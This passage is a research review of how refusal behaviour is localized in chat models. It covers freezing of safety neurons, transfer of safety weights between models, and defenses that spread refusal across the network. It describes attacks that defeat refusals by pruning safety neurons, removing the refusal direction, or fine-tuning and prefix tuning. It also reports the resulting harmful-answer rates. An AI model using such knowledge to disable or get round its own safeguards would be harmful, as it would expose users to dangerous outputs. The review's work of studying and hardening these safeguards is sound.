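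Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that refusal should be concentrated in few parts of the network because it involves a simple choice. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing the request, and to refuse in a standard way.

Li and Kim sorted the neurons and channels of two chat models into those needed only for safety, only for general ability, for both, or for neither. The safety-only group made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing it raised the average rate of harmful answers from 10% to 66% in the first model and from 15.5% to 86.5% in the second, while accuracy fell by less than 4 points in both. But about 71% of the neurons and channels in Llama-2-7B-Chat served both safety and general ability. Li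 and Kim therefore write that safety relies on the small group but is not constructed by it.

### Protecting the important parts

If a few components carry refusal, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing two-thirds of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights, starting with those most important for safety. Freezing made little difference when they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples, lowering the share of harmful requests it complied with from 94% to 89%. It helped more with only 10 examples, lowering the share from 53% to 23%.

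Li and Kim report more success, but their protection was also partial. They fine-tuned both models on Dolly and froze either the safety-only units and the top 6% of the shared units, or both groups entirely:

| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After, nothing frozen | After, safety-only and 6% of shared units frozen | After, both groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
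| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing both groups leaves only about 28% of the units trainable, and harmful answers still increased more than fivefold.

Refusal can erode even when no weights change. Li and Kim cite an earlier result for prefix tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only extra vectors for the attention layers to read. After prefix tuning on harmless Alpaca data, the rate of highly harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.3% to 24.8%. Neither damage to a few important weights nor the erasure of a small update can explain this increase.

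A growing push toward compliance could explain why fine-tuning can break refusals even when the components that support them are frozen, because freezing those components doesn't stop the opposing contributions from growing. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. But a new push could also defeat a refusal that had faced no opposition. Frozen components can also contribute less because their inputs have changed.

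### Moving refusal into another model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, worked in the opposite direction, copying weights from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. A hybrid with all the MLP weights from RealSafe-R1-7B refused 61 of them, while one with all the attention weights refused 8.

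They also copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 were the most useful single block in all six main searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. But in the larger test, this block produced only 13 refusals on its own, so most of the transferable refusal depended on other blocks or on a combination of blocks.

In five of the six searches, adding a safety-trained block sometimes made a hybrid refuse less. In one search, refusals fell from 24 of 30 prompts with six blocks to 19 with all seven, and in the larger test they fell from 64 of 100 to 61. Some blocks may reduce refusal to offset others that increase it too much. But the drops could also have occurred because the copied blocks had to work with attention layers that lacked the same safety training, or because the search added the most helpful blocks first. Zong and colleagues didn't separate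 supporting from opposing contributions, so the drops are only weak evidence of cancellation.

### Different training, different weak points

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse, using three methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate good answers. The second adds written reasoning about whether each request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then measured how much individual components affected refusal by swapping the components' outputs between harmful and harmless prompts.

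In Gemma-2-9B, refusal didn't depend on a few components. After supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, all the components they tested supported refusal to a similar extent, which they describe as redundant encoding. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, one late attention head opposed refusal after all three kinds of training. The table compares opposing components with the rate of harmful answers on a set of harmful requests, many of them disguised:

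| Model | Training | Main opposing component reported | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | −0.33 | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | −0.20 | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | −0.15 | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | None | 31.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | −0.44 | 7.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | None | 0.0% |

In Llama, weaker opposition goes with fewer harmful answers, which fits cancellation, but the results for Gemma and Qwen3-8B don't. Gemma's supervised version had no opposing component among those tested and gave harmful answers four times as often as the version trained with reasoning, which had a strong one. In Qwen3-8B, training with reasoning produced an MLP that strongly opposed refusal (−0.36), yet this version gave fewer harmful answers than the supervised one (4.3% versus 7.4%).

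These comparisons can't show whether cancellation explains fragile refusals. A single opposing component is only part of the total opposition, and disguised requests don't test the effect of damaging the network. ORPO also used somewhat different training data. Nguyen and colleagues tried steering the opposing head in Llama toward refusal, which comes close to testing whether weaker opposition makes refusal stronger. But the model started repeating single tokens or the question, so they couldn't reliably measure the effect.

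The three methods left different weaknesses. Supervised versions of Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings. After ORPO training, Gemma gave no harmful answers on this test, but it refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 0.8% after training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method combined widely distributed refusal, intact general abilities and behavior that developers can correct with small edits.

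### Defenses that spread refusal out

If concentration is the problem, spreading refusal across more neurons should help. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) give a chat model further preference training while gradually switching off the neurons its refusals depend on most, so the rest of the network has to learn to refuse without them. After training, they switch the neurons back on.

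They tested four models against an attack that prunes safety neurons and one that removes the refusal direction. The attack scores run from 0 for safe answers to 1 for detailed harmful ones:

| Model | Pruning attack, before and after defense | Direction removed, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
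| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

The defense held up fairly well when the attack pruned three times as many neurons, with scores between 0.25 and 0.39. It did little harm to general ability, with a largest drop of 3.7 points across five tests, and truthfulness scores rose by 9 to 14 points. The refusal rates for harmless requests may look better than they would on a different test set, because the training data included other prompts from the same one.

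Part of the improvement came from the extra training alone. In Gemma, the full method lowered the pruning score from 0.71 to 0.23. The same training lowered it to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, so targeting the safety neurons accounts for a little over half of the gain. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't directly measure how widely refusal was distributed afterward, and they excluded fine-tuning attacks.

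In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a similar defense called distributed safety alignment. During training, it keeps the 8,000 neurons that most support refusal switched off and randomly drops 15% of the remaining activations, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group of neurons. In four Qwen2.5 models, their strongest pruning attack produced harmful answers to 248 to 279 of 313 requests before the defense and 9 to 30 after it. The defended models did at least as well as before on the ability tests. The method requires retraining most of the network's parameters but doesn't slow the finished model.

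Much of this gain may also come from ordinary safety training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the full method reduced harmful answers under the pruning attack from 279 to 9, but plain fine-tuning and partial versions of the method reduced them to between 21 and 38.

Distributing refusal over more neurons didn't always protect models against removal of the refusal direction. With that direction removed, Qwen2.5-7B gave 299 harmful answers before the defense and 289 after it, while Llama-3.2-3B's count fell from 133 to 17. The defense may have helped Qwen so little because many of the model's neurons still write along the same direction, so removing it eliminates all their contributions at once.

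### Why the defenses would help either way

The success of these defenses doesn't show that concentration made refusals fragile, because spreading out a refusal that relies on cancellation would also make it sturdier. In the formula s × R / √n, making n a hundred times larger reduces the relative error of the margin to a tenth for any fixed cancellation ratio R. The benefit would disappear only if R grew in proportion to √n, as it does when contributions have random signs.

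The random dropping in distributed safety alignment could even reduce cancellation. Dropping 15% of activations and scaling up the rest to compensate gives each neuron's contribution a relative error of √(0.15/0.85), or 0.42. If the neurons act on the margin directly, the error in a margin of 2 has a standard deviation of:

- 6.6 for one +12 and one −10
- 0.84 for a single +2
- 0.19 for twenty contributions of +0.1

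Training a model to refuse reliably under this noise therefore discourages both large opposing terms and reliance on a single supporting one.

Both defenses may also enlarge the margin, because they bring back the original neurons after the rest of the network has learned to refuse without them. If the original neurons and the newly trained ones each contribute +2, the margin doubles, which would help even if thin margins were the only problem.

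Xie and colleagues estimated whether switching off each neuron would make the model's refusals less likely or more likely. They set a neuron's score to zero if switching it off would make refusals more likely, because they only needed the neurons that support refusal. Adding up the discarded values separately would give a first estimate of the total contribution opposing refusal, although gradient-based estimates like these can be badly wrong when components interact.

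### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would compare refusals that differ in cancellation ratio but have the same margin and the same effective number of contributions. No published study appears to have done this. It could work as follows:

1. Train several copies of one base model to refuse, adding a term to the loss that either penalizes or encourages contributions against refusal. Unlearning researchers have already used a similar penalty on neurons with negative influence.
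2. Measure every head's and neuron's contribution to the refusal margin on harmful requests, starting from zero. Select groups of requests with matching margins and matching n but different values of R.
3. Disturb all copies in the same ways, using random noise, weaker support, weaker opposition, and an equal weakening of both sides.
4. Record the change in the margin as well as the answers.
5. Repeat the test on suppressions that have nothing to do with safety, such as avoiding a forbidden word.

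Suppose two groups of refusals each have an effective number of 100, and noise gives each contribution a relative error of 50%. In the group with a ratio of 1, the margin has a relative error of 5% and almost never changes sign. In the group with a ratio of 11, the relative error is 55%, and about 3% of the refusals should fail. Equal damage to both sides should not change the decisions in either group.

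Researchers have to measure the contributions again after each disturbance, because one side may react to the other and because damage can change a contribution's sign as well as shrink it. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) shows such a sign change on the task with two names, which would also make a good control. Before pruning, the negative name movers opposed the right answer, contributing about −2.1 to it. Pruning could make that contribution positive.

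If refusals and the control behaviors both become more fragile as R rises, cancellation causes fragility in general, not just in safety behaviors. If fragility depends on n and not on R, concentration is the better explanation. If refusals still fail more often than control behaviors with the same margin, n and R, something else must cause the extra failures, perhaps the small size of the safety update. Comparing rounding with random noise of the same size would test that, as it would for unlearning.
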